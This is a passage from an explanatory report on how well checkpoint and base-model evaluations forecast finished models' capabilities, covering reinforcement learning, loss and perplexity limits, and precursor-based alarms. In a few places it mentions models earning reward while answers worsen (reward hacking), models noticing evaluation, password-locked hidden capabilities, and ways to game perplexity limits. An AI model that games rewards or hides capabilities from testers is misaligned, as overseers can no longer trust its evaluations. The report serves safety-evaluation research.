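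Yue and colleagues also found that none of six common training algorithms came close to making full use of the base model's abilities. On math problems like those used in training, the trained models' success rate on the first attempt stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's rate of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. Better post-training could close some of that gap without any change to pretraining. A checkpoint's score over many attempts is therefore a rough guide to what current or future post-training methods might make reliable.

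The evidence from programming is weaker because the models in those comparisons had already received some post-training before reinforcement learning began. One had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The results show that reinforcement learning did little to widen the range of problems those models could solve, but they don't show what a base model could have done.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its own base model at every number of attempts. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, likewise found that imitating a strong teacher works very well for smaller models, but that going beyond the teacher takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A base model's score is therefore not an upper limit if the developer has a stronger model to teach it. A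 reviewer would need to ask whether the developer has such a model, particularly one it has not released.

### Lucky guesses, longer training and useless successes

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, so a base model's success over many attempts may be weak evidence of reasoning ability.

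In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the model trained by reinforcement learning outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

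A small AI model judged the reasoning because there were too many solutions for people to read. The researchers had it check each solution several times and reviewed some of its hardest judgments themselves, but it can still make mistakes. Yue and colleagues had done a smaller check by hand on the AIME 2024 problems that the base model rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six clear cases. The two results could both be right if the base model can reason its way to many of these answers but needs far more attempts than a count of correct answers suggests.

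Wen and colleagues found no such advantage on easier tests, where the base model quickly reached sound solutions on its own. The trained model also did no better on Minerva. It had trained only on math problems with whole-number answers, while many Minerva questions are about physics. On AIME 2024, sound reasoning improved noticeably within the first 20 steps of a repeat training run that lasted more than two weeks, so the base model was probably already close to having this ability.

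Another reply is that most of these experiments stopped too early. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, found new patterns of reasoning after longer training. Its researchers suspected that earlier projects had stayed within one subject and ended before the model had explored much. They also acknowledged that training had somewhat reduced what the model could solve when given many attempts. Four of them later co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, which found that losses outnumber gains, so the matter remains unsettled even among the people who proposed longer training. Wen and colleagues also cite a project in which the trained model kept its lead over the base model at up to 1,024 attempts, notably on recent programming problems, where guessing rarely works.

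A further objection is that many attempts help only someone who can recognize a success. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its practical use. Reinforcement learning can make a huge difference to practical use when a task has several stages. Suppose a task has five stages and the base model succeeds at each one 20% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 3,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate at each stage to 80%, the model will complete the task about one time in three.

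Someone using the base model who can check each stage before starting the next would need only about five attempts per stage, or 25 in total. If they could learn the result only at the end, they would find the base model useless and the trained model very useful. For tasks that can be checked only at the end, making an ability reliable increases the danger about as much as creating it, even though researchers would describe the two quite differently.

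### A controlled experiment

People outside the company don't know exactly what a commercial base model was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether a skill is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on artificial word problems. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue of the study above.) The problems were about things like animals in a zoo, and each problem's difficulty was the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it.

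Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to copies of the model, using problems from a different range of difficulty for each copy. A solution counted only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses. The clearest gains came from practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range:

| Test problems | Base model, with 128 attempts | After reinforcement learning on 11 to 14 operations |
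|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 operations | Solves nearly all | Better on the first attempt, no better with 128 |
| 11 to 14 operations | Solves some | Better with 128 attempts |
| 15 to 20 operations | Solves almost none | Better with 128 attempts |

This table partly supports both sides of the dispute. On familiar problems, reinforcement learning only made the model more reliable, as Yue and colleagues had found on standard math tests. On harder problems, it expanded what the model could solve, with gains of up to 42% at 128 attempts. Those gains faded when the practice problems were too easy or much too hard.

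The bottom row matters most for safety testing. A careful tester who gave the base model 128 attempts at those problems would have seen almost no successes, and the score would have been accurate. The model then learned to solve some of them by practicing on easier ones. Poor elicitation would not have caused the low score, and more elicitation would probably not have raised it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model needs to have seen a subject in pretraining. They set the word problems in two kinds of story. One kind appeared throughout pretraining at all levels of difficulty, while the other appeared rarely or not at all, and only in the simplest problems. When the rarer kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning on both kinds didn't transfer the skill to the rarer kind. At 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations.

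This fits the results in *Deep Ignorance*, where models that had never been trained on certain biology papers had trouble learning the material later. If a large model lacks the basic facts of a dangerous subject, reinforcement learning alone probably won't supply them. But a regulator couldn't use 1% as a threshold. In this experiment, 0.1% of pretraining was about 10 million tokens, but in a run the size of Olmo 3's, it would be almost 6 billion, which is plenty of text on a narrow subject.

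Mid-training also improved results when total compute was held fixed. A model mid-trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations and then trained with reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than one given reinforcement learning alone. A checkpoint taken after mid-training should therefore be a better guide to the finished model than one taken at the end of pretraining.

The researchers advise developers to train a model on problems that it fails at first but solves in some of many attempts. Safety testers can use the same criterion to identify dangerous tasks that reinforcement learning could soon teach the model to do reliably, such as one that a checkpoint completes once in a hundred attempts. Slightly harder tasks are worth testing again after post-training begins. The experiment used tiny models and simple arithmetic, so it shows that reinforcement learning can add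 new capabilities, but not how often this happens in large commercial models.

### Agents

An agent can try things, look at the results and change course, so it may gain more from reinforcement learning than a model that answers a math problem in one go. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a model that could search a small set of documents. Some questions required two searches, because the model needed the first result to know what to look for next. An example would be finding the nationality of a particular film's director.

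The researchers gave the model 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, before and after reinforcement learning. It solved 77 before and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. Its success rate on the first attempt fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%, and the trained model pulled ahead only with more attempts. Yue and colleagues had seen the reverse pattern in math. Zhai and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had given the agent new capabilities.

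The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If each of the six questions whose result changed had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. On math problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of the normal variation. Missing a question 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve it, because a model with a 1% success rate will fail 64 times in a row slightly more than half the time.

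Comparing reinforcement learning with imitation gave a firmer result. Another copy of the model was trained to imitate 200 worked examples of the same questions used for reinforcement learning. Of the 100 test questions, the reinforcement learning copy solved nine that the imitation copy couldn't, and the reverse was true for only one. The imitation copy also tried far fewer different searches. This is a reason to be careful with fine-tuned copies in checkpoint testing, because training on a small set of worked examples can narrow what a copy can do. Testing the unchanged checkpoint as well would show whether that has happened.

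All these copies started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and no attempt went beyond five rounds of searching. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, contradicts Zhai and colleagues. It describes the base model's limits as "largely unbreached" because models learn only from their own attempts, can choose among a vast number of actions and rarely earn a reward.

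Longer tasks also require planning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips that had to satisfy many conditions at once. Training on about 1,000 tasks of mixed difficulty gave the best results, both on trip planning and on other kinds of task. The experiments examined how to train an agent, not where its ability comes from, but they suggest that a developer may need surprisingly few tasks to change what an agent can do. If practice tasks for a dangerous skill are equally effective, a checkpoint's clean test result could soon be out of date.

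On short software tasks, the starting model matters a great deal. In the Nvidia experiment described earlier, fine-tuning on examples raised base models' scores from zero to within 10 points of the developers' finished versions. This is good evidence for testing fine-tuned copies on tasks of this length, but much weaker evidence for doing so on tasks that take days, where an agent must repeatedly recover from its own mistakes.

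### Did reinforcement learning speed up progress?

If post-training adds a lot of capability, progress should have sped up when companies began to invest heavily in it. Epoch AI looked for such a speed-up in its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In data up to December 2025, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. The speed-up could plausibly be from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

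The dates don't quite match, because OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated change. Epoch AI's 90% range for the date of the change, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before that release. Companies may have used more reinforcement learning in earlier models without saying so, but the index can't show whether they did. The analysis also compared only straight lines, with and without a bend, so a curve that steepens gradually might fit just as well.

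Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted a wider range of curves to four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit was a separate trend for reasoning models, which started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. The fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. However, it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

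These trends don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because over the same few months companies also began to let models write out long reasoning and use more compute on each answer. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover math and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

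Comparing models with similar pretraining better isolates the effect of post-training. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Kaplan, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss in OpenAI's published figures, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index. GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than the reasoning model o3 but scores lower, 137 against 149.

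Epoch AI's own index gives similar scores and puts o1 12 to 14 points above the versions of GPT-4o, a gain that would take 10 or 11 months at the pace of progress since April 2024. The same data include estimates from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate is 9 minutes for GPT-4o and 39 minutes for o1. A reviewer who saw only the pretraining loss would have had no reason to expect either difference.

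Part of the difference comes from the extra reasoning that o1 does before it answers, and two models with the same loss may not share a base model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 do share one, and their METR estimates are closer, at 18 and 27 minutes, with wide, overlapping margins of error. DeepSeek-R1's training concentrated on math and programming puzzles, whereas METR's tasks are longer pieces of practical work, so DeepSeek-R1 may be another case of a model improving mainly at what it practiced.

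In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) saw a problem for laws that cover models based on the scale of their pretraining, because a model could become much more capable without any increase in that scale.

### Where the base model is a good guide

Post-training changes factual knowledge least. DeepSeek published scores for five versions of its model, from DeepSeek-R1-Zero to the finished DeepSeek-R1. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the first version scored 30.3 and the last scored 30.1, with a low of 17.8 in between. On Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, the score rose from 12.2 to 53.3, mostly after the developers added code-engineering examples and other general training data. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero had been through reinforcement learning, so these scores don't show what happened right after pretraining. They do fit the biology results in *Deep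 Ignorance*.

| Type of skill | Is the base model a good guide? | What would make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Yes | Post-training on new material from the subject, or a search tool |
| Math and programming problems that the base model sometimes solves | Yes, if the tester allows many attempts and checks the reasoning | Testing with one attempt, or a low limit on length |
| Harder combinations of skills the base model already has | No | Practice on slightly easier problems can bring them within reach |
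| Following instructions and using tools | Only after fine-tuning a copy | Fine-tuning on too few or too narrow examples |
| Short software tasks | Fairly good, after fine-tuning a copy | Large-scale practice on similar tasks |
| Long tasks with no check until the end | No | Small gains at each stage multiply |
| Skills that a stronger model can teach | No | Distillation from an unreleased model |

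How much post-training adds to a dangerous capability depends largely on whether a program can check success automatically, because automatic checking makes large-scale reinforcement learning practical. A program can check whether an attack on a test computer worked, so cyberattack skills could grow a great deal after pretraining, even if the developer trains the model only on ordinary programming and security tasks. Checking whether a laboratory protocol works takes people, materials and often weeks. A base model's biology knowledge is therefore likely to remain a fair guide to the finished model's, but its results on a simulated cyberattack could be out of date within days of the start of reinforcement learning.

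## Can a checkpoint's results forecast the finished model?

A developer who tests a checkpoint usually wants to know about the finished model. The developer might try to predict its loss, its benchmark scores, or when it will acquire a particular skill. Loss is fairly easy to predict, and benchmark scores are harder. Researchers have so far made their best forecasts of new skills on very small models learning one simple task.

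### Predicting the loss

Loss is predictable because it falls along a smooth curve as a model and its training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), described the curve with this formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The developer fits E, A, B, α and β to the results of a handful of small training runs, and can then estimate the loss of a large model before training it. With β around 0.3, doubling the data reduces the last term by about a fifth. The formula describes finished runs, in which the learning rate has already fallen, so a checkpoint from partway through a run will usually have a somewhat higher loss than the formula predicts.

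Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In the November 2026 post that gave OpenAI's figures, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as building a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. In this view, most other techniques only make use of the intelligence that compression produces. If that is right, loss tracks the source of new abilities, including those nobody has thought to test for.

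In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that such figures use natural logarithms, so the range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 (ln 2 ≈ 0.693). A model at that level would give the correct next token in OpenAI's code a typical probability of about 50%, compared with about 40% for GPT-4.

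Those percentages don't explain why any particular ability appears there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer can predict next month's loss to two decimal places without knowing what the model will be able to do.

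Even the loss is hard to predict from one generation of models to the next. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the old line from February to November 2026 would have predicted a fall of about 0.02, while the new line gives about 0.12.

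The scaling formula applies only while the developer keeps the same data and training methods. Changing them changes the formula's constants, so this case isn't a failure of the formula. Within a single run, the data and methods stay mostly the same, at least until mid-training, so loss forecasts from a checkpoint are much more reliable than forecasts about the next model.

Researchers disagree about whether the faster pace will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that publicly known events explain most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI would then have had a backlog of ideas and computing power to use up, leading to a rapid fall for a while and then a slower one. gw criticized METR for leaving out this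 explanation. The next few models should help settle the disagreement. Raschka would also like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

The way loss was measured might also partly explain the curve's shape. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise and hide some of the progress between those models. That could make the early part of the curve look flatter than it should, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026.

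### When loss stays still and capability doesn't

Except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's base models changed little between GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The finished products improved enormously over the same period, and Epoch AI found that capabilities were advancing faster than before. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

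Individual models show the same pattern. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on Anthropic's capability index but have almost the same log-perplexity, about 0.904 and 0.902, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

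If post-training improves at a steady pace, a forecaster could add the expected gain to what the base model's loss predicts. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), tried this with 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Their sizes ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text from after all the models' training data ended, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

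score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model),

where the score is the finished model's result on Epoch AI's index. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. For a given base-model perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. That is about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open reasoning models improved overall.

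This is some of the most direct evidence that a base model's results are informative about the finished model's. But Ivanov fitted the formula to the same 19 models that it describes, which is easier than predicting new ones. The models also differ hugely in size, which makes it easier to explain a large share of the variation in their scores. The unexplained 10% still leaves a typical error of about a third of the standard deviation, or about 3 points if the standard deviation were 10.

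The result also means that a base model's finished score depends on when it is post-trained. If a company stores a base model for a year and then applies the latest post-training, the estimated score should rise by about 7 points, even though the base model hasn't changed. A reviewer would need to know when post-training will happen and keep updating the forecast for as long as the company keeps the checkpoint. Ivanov is unsure whether the trend holds for leading closed models.

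### Loss as a safety limit

Pachocki wants developers to use loss to set safety limits as well as to track progress. They would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One requirement for crossing a limit would be a successor to today's main monitoring method, reading a model's written reasoning. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki says this is urgent because he expects current auditing methods to degrade further and models to get better at noticing when they are being evaluated.

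According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan agreed that loss was useful but listed three drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can also change the loss by changing how they train the model or format the evaluation. Finally, a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models capable. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

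Ivanov estimated the size of the first drawback. If the trend in open models also held for closed ones, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, because finished models would keep improving even if base models did not. Halving the pace could still be worthwhile. But companies might put more effort into post-training once a limit kept them from improving base models, and the trend doesn't account for this because it comes from a period without a limit.

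A perplexity limit also gives companies an unusual incentive to make their models look less capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while hardly reducing the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are even easier to game, but agreed that it would be simple to sabotage a model's results on a particular dataset.

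Measurements made honestly can mislead too. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because perplexity also rewards confidence. Suppose two models each predict ten words, choosing between two options each time. The first gives the right word a 60% probability nine times and 40% once, so it gets nine words right with a loss of 0.55. The second gives the right word a 95% probability eight times and 40% twice, so it gets only eight right, but its loss is 0.22 and its perplexity is therefore lower.

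Differences between tokenizers also make it hard to compare losses across companies. Suppose a model's total surprisal over a stretch of code is 910. If its tokenizer splits the code into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.91, which is GPT-4's figure. If the tokenizer produces 1,300 tokens instead, equally good predictions give a loss of 0.70, which is within the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

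Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes this effect, and Davidmanheim reports that several OpenAI employees quickly said an adjustment would be easy. The choice of text is a harder problem. According to oaoage, Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the levels. A shared public dataset would allow direct comparisons, but companies would have to keep it out of their training data. Ord worried that OpenAI's use of code exaggerates recent progress, because newer models train on more of it. Ivanov found that perplexities on code, web text and miscellaneous text correlated strongly, and that the choice of text made little difference to the main result.

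Limits on loss also don't stop companies from accumulating better training methods, which Lorica noted they could do during a pause. Stein-Perlman made the same point and added that the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole those methods. Stein-Perlman preferred limits on computing power or delays before companies deploy new models.

### Predicting a benchmark score

Researchers usually forecast benchmark scores by predicting the loss first. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small models with about 1% of the compute of the two larger models they wanted to predict. They first used model size and the amount of training data to predict the loss on a task's answers. Then they used an S-shaped curve, also fitted to the small models, to convert that loss into accuracy.

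On four multiple-choice tests, predictions for the two larger models (7 and 13 billion parameters) were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Scores were harder to predict on tasks where they varied more from checkpoint to checkpoint.

Because the curve is S-shaped, forecasts are least precise while a skill is improving fastest, which is also when a safety team most needs them. Suppose accuracy rises from 25% to 95% as loss falls, and each 0.01 drop in loss adds 1.75 percentage points in the steepest part of the curve. An error of 0.02 in the predicted loss would then shift the predicted accuracy by 3.5 points. Near either end of the curve, the same error would barely change it.

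The predicted scores were for base models on tests that suit them, so the small error doesn't apply to finished models. The smaller Olmo 3 model gained 36 points in math during mid-training alone, and the project on priming base models for agent work found that measurements that took little compute didn't correlate closely enough with later agent scores to guide its choices. To predict a finished model's score, a developer would need small models that had gone through the same later stages, or copies of the checkpoint that had been put through those stages early.

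Agent benchmarks have a better record of public forecasts that researchers can now check. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) used data from 38 existing models to compare six ways of predicting scores. It then used models' release dates to predict their ratings in human comparisons, and used those ratings to predict agent scores. It forecast that at the start of 2026, an agent with little elicitation would fix 54% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would fix 87%.

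Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, fixed 80.9% of the problems in the company's own tests and about 74% with a deliberately minimal scaffold. The forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high, and the forecast for lightly elicited agents was about 20 points too low. The models had improved so much that elaborate elicitation added less than the forecasters expected. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent gains from letting models use more compute on each answer.

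For safety work, the 20-point miss is the more worrying, because it concerns what people could do with little effort. These are also forecasts of what the whole field will achieve by a given date. They aren't based on a checkpoint, and a developer can't use them to predict whether its current model will be above or below the trend.

### Predicting when a skill will appear

Extending a curve doesn't help when the score is still at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tune models that are too weak to do a task without extra training. Fine-tuning makes the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in even weaker ones. The researchers measure how the point where the skill appears shifts with the amount of data, then extrapolate to little or no fine-tuning to estimate how good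 an ordinary model must be before it has the skill.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports that this method could predict whether a skill would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. If it also worked within a single run, where compute grows with the number of tokens, a checkpoint a quarter of the way through could be used to predict whether the finished model would have the skill. The larger Olmo 3 model reached that point after about 11 days of pretraining, so a warning then would have come more than a month before pretraining ended.

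Relying on this method to forecast dangerous skills would probably be optimistic. The researchers tested it on ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, where they already knew when the skill appeared. It also forecasts how a base model will perform when prompted with examples, which leaves out later gains from mid-training or reinforcement learning. For a dangerous skill, a tester would need enough examples to compare training on small and large amounts of data, and collecting them could be hazardous.

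Memorization is a narrower problem, but forecasts of it can be tested exactly, because a model either reproduces a given passage or doesn't. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman and colleagues (2023) examined whether developers could predict, before they finished training a large model, which passages of its training data it would memorize. Early checkpoints of the large model were a better guide than smaller models that had finished training. This is encouraging for checkpoint testing, although recalling a passage is much simpler than planning an attack.

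The same study gives a reason to treat the two kinds of error differently. Barez and colleagues explain that a missed warning means training a full model that leaks a passage, whereas a false alarm only wastes a cheap trial run. Biderman and colleagues therefore aimed to miss as few memorized passages as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. A false alarm does more harm once the main run is under way, because it could leave thousands of processors idle. A company would then have a strong incentive to raise the alarm threshold, which would cause it to miss more real dangers.

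Developers can also use a few tests to forecast how often a rare behavior will occur in wide use. Barez and colleagues describe how Jones and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful responses, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probabilities of a harmful answer among the test queries rose predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could extrapolate to up to a thousand times as many queries. A tester could apply this method to a checkpoint, but the forecast would hold only for that checkpoint, because further training changes the probabilities.

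### Warning signs inside the model

Internal changes that precede a capability may be detectable before test scores improve. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", a model with this ability predicts "C". Transformers, the usual design for language models, do this with parts called induction heads. Howe used another part, the previous-token head, as the precursor. It tracks which token came just before each position and usually forms before induction heads do.

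The main experiment trained 30 tiny two-layer transformers, identical except for their random starting points, on an artificial language. An alarm went off when the previous-token score reached 0.10. Induction counted as present once two checks in a row showed that the model had gained 2 log units from copying repeated text, about a sevenfold increase in probability.

Models acquired the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training time, and the order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the skill appeared (a rank correlation of 0.977). Training loss predicted the order equally well, but gave a median of only 50 steps' warning. A high correlation is therefore not enough for early warning, because a signal can rank the runs perfectly and still come too late to be useful.

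To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn the skill. Ten of them saw a version of the language without repetition, which left nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, which is too few for induction. None set off the alarm. Howe then fixed the forecasting rules and tested them on new runs:

| Test | Runs where the skill appeared within the forecast interval | False alarms |
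|---|---|---|
| Original setup, held-out starting points | 15 of 15 | None in 15 blocked runs |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | None in 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | None in 3 |
| New learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

The simple alarm failed when Howe designed a harder test. In a new language, keeping track of the previous token was useful even without induction, so the precursor formed in every model, including those that could never learn induction. The alarm therefore went off falsely in all 10 runs where induction was blocked. Combining it with an early sign of copying in the model's behavior removed all the false alarms and increased the median warning time to 1,900 steps. A change in the training data can thus raise the same alarm's false-alarm rate from zero to 100%.

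The gap between the alarm and the skill's appearance wasn't fixed at 975 steps either. Halving the learning rate, or the number of examples per step, more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time the skill took to appear, with a median of 84%. Howe therefore multiplied the alarm time by 1.11 and 1.36 to get the ends of the forecast interval, and used this revised rule in the last test in the table.

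If the same fraction held for a dangerous skill that appeared on day 30 of pretraining, the alarm would go off on about day 25, and the forecast would be that the skill would appear between day 28 and day 34. That would leave time for some tests, but not for a lengthy trial with people. Howe doesn't know why the fraction is so stable or whether it holds for other skills.

In larger public models, the precursor also came first. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo 2 had the precursor but showed no sign of induction. It had induction by the next checkpoint Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens. In the first OLMo generation, these two checkpoints were at 8 and 12 billion tokens. The real gaps may be shorter, because these partly reflect which checkpoints the developers published. At the speed of the larger Olmo 3 run, training on 20 billion tokens took less than four hours. Induction appears very early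 in training, so a skill that appears later might allow more notice, but developers would still need to check the model frequently to use this kind of warning.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. There were no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 9% for runs of the same kind. A developer would probably need many monitors, one for each skill of concern. If 20 independent monitors each had a 5% chance of a false alarm during a run, the chance of at least one would be 64%.

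### Will the signals work on the next model?

Barez and colleagues object that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers usually wait until training is over, work out how the model performs a skill, and then search old checkpoints for an early sign of it. Because they already know roughly when the skill appeared and have many candidate signals to choose from, they are likely to find one that rose beforehand, even if it would not have stood out during the run.

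The survey describes several signals that might pass a real test of prediction. Circuits for recalling facts form before a model starts to acquire the facts, and attention patterns related to grammar form before grammatical ability improves sharply. Other work tracks the local learning coefficient, which describes how flat the loss is around the model's current parameters. It changes at the same points in training as known stages of development, but no one has yet used it to predict such a stage.

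Howe's tests on new runs partly answer this objection, because Howe fixed the rules before the runs existed. But the tests cover only one skill, and other researchers had already found its precursor. Howe did all the work on a single graphics card and recorded the predictions in a personal public repository, and no outside body held them. Most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor, and finding one for cyberattacks or deception would itself be a research project.

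A leading developer also has only one large run at a time, so it can't compare 30 copies with different random starting points. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that skills usually appear at similar stages across such copies, but that a few runs differ substantially. The single run behind a developer's forecast could be one of those exceptions.

Alarms can also stop working when the training method changes. Howe also studied 466 runs of small models that first memorize their training examples and only much later learn the general rule, a pattern known as grokking. A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median notice of 10,400 steps on familiar runs, with few false alarms. When the training method changed, the notice fell sharply because the change disrupted the signals that had kept false alarms down. A different signal, which had seemed to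 give 34,200 steps of notice, was mostly detecting the experimenter's changes to training rather than the approaching skill. Developers change their methods with every generation of models, so they would have to recalibrate their alarms each time.

Post-training needs its own forecasts. Barez and colleagues describe a predictor of reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards while its answers get worse for users. The predictor used measurements from successive post-training checkpoints, including uncertainty in the reward and how far the model had drifted from its starting point, and had an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 would be chance. But reward hacking is a propensity, and a similar predictor for a dangerous capability would need examples of models that acquired it during post-training and models that didn't.

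The blocked runs are probably the most practical part of the small experiments for developers to copy. Howe suggests building a library of models that cannot learn a given skill and checking that an alarm does not go off for them. Something close to this already exists for biology in the *Deep Ignorance* models, which O'Brien and colleagues trained without documents on threat-related biology. A developer could run a proposed biology alarm on checkpoints of these filtered models and of the unfiltered model. If it went off for both, it would be responding to something other than the hazardous knowledge, such as general progress in reading scientific text.

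## What does a low score on a checkpoint prove?

If a checkpoint fails to work out how to break into a test computer, the testers know only that their own attempts didn't work. If it succeeds, it can break into computers like that one, whatever prompts and tools the testers used.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability. The paper defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself, gets it to do the task well. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not. A tester can therefore show that a capability exists with one successful prompt, but would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to show that it doesn't.

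A low score is weaker evidence still about the finished model, which may gain abilities that no test of the checkpoint could have found.

### How reassuring is a clean result?

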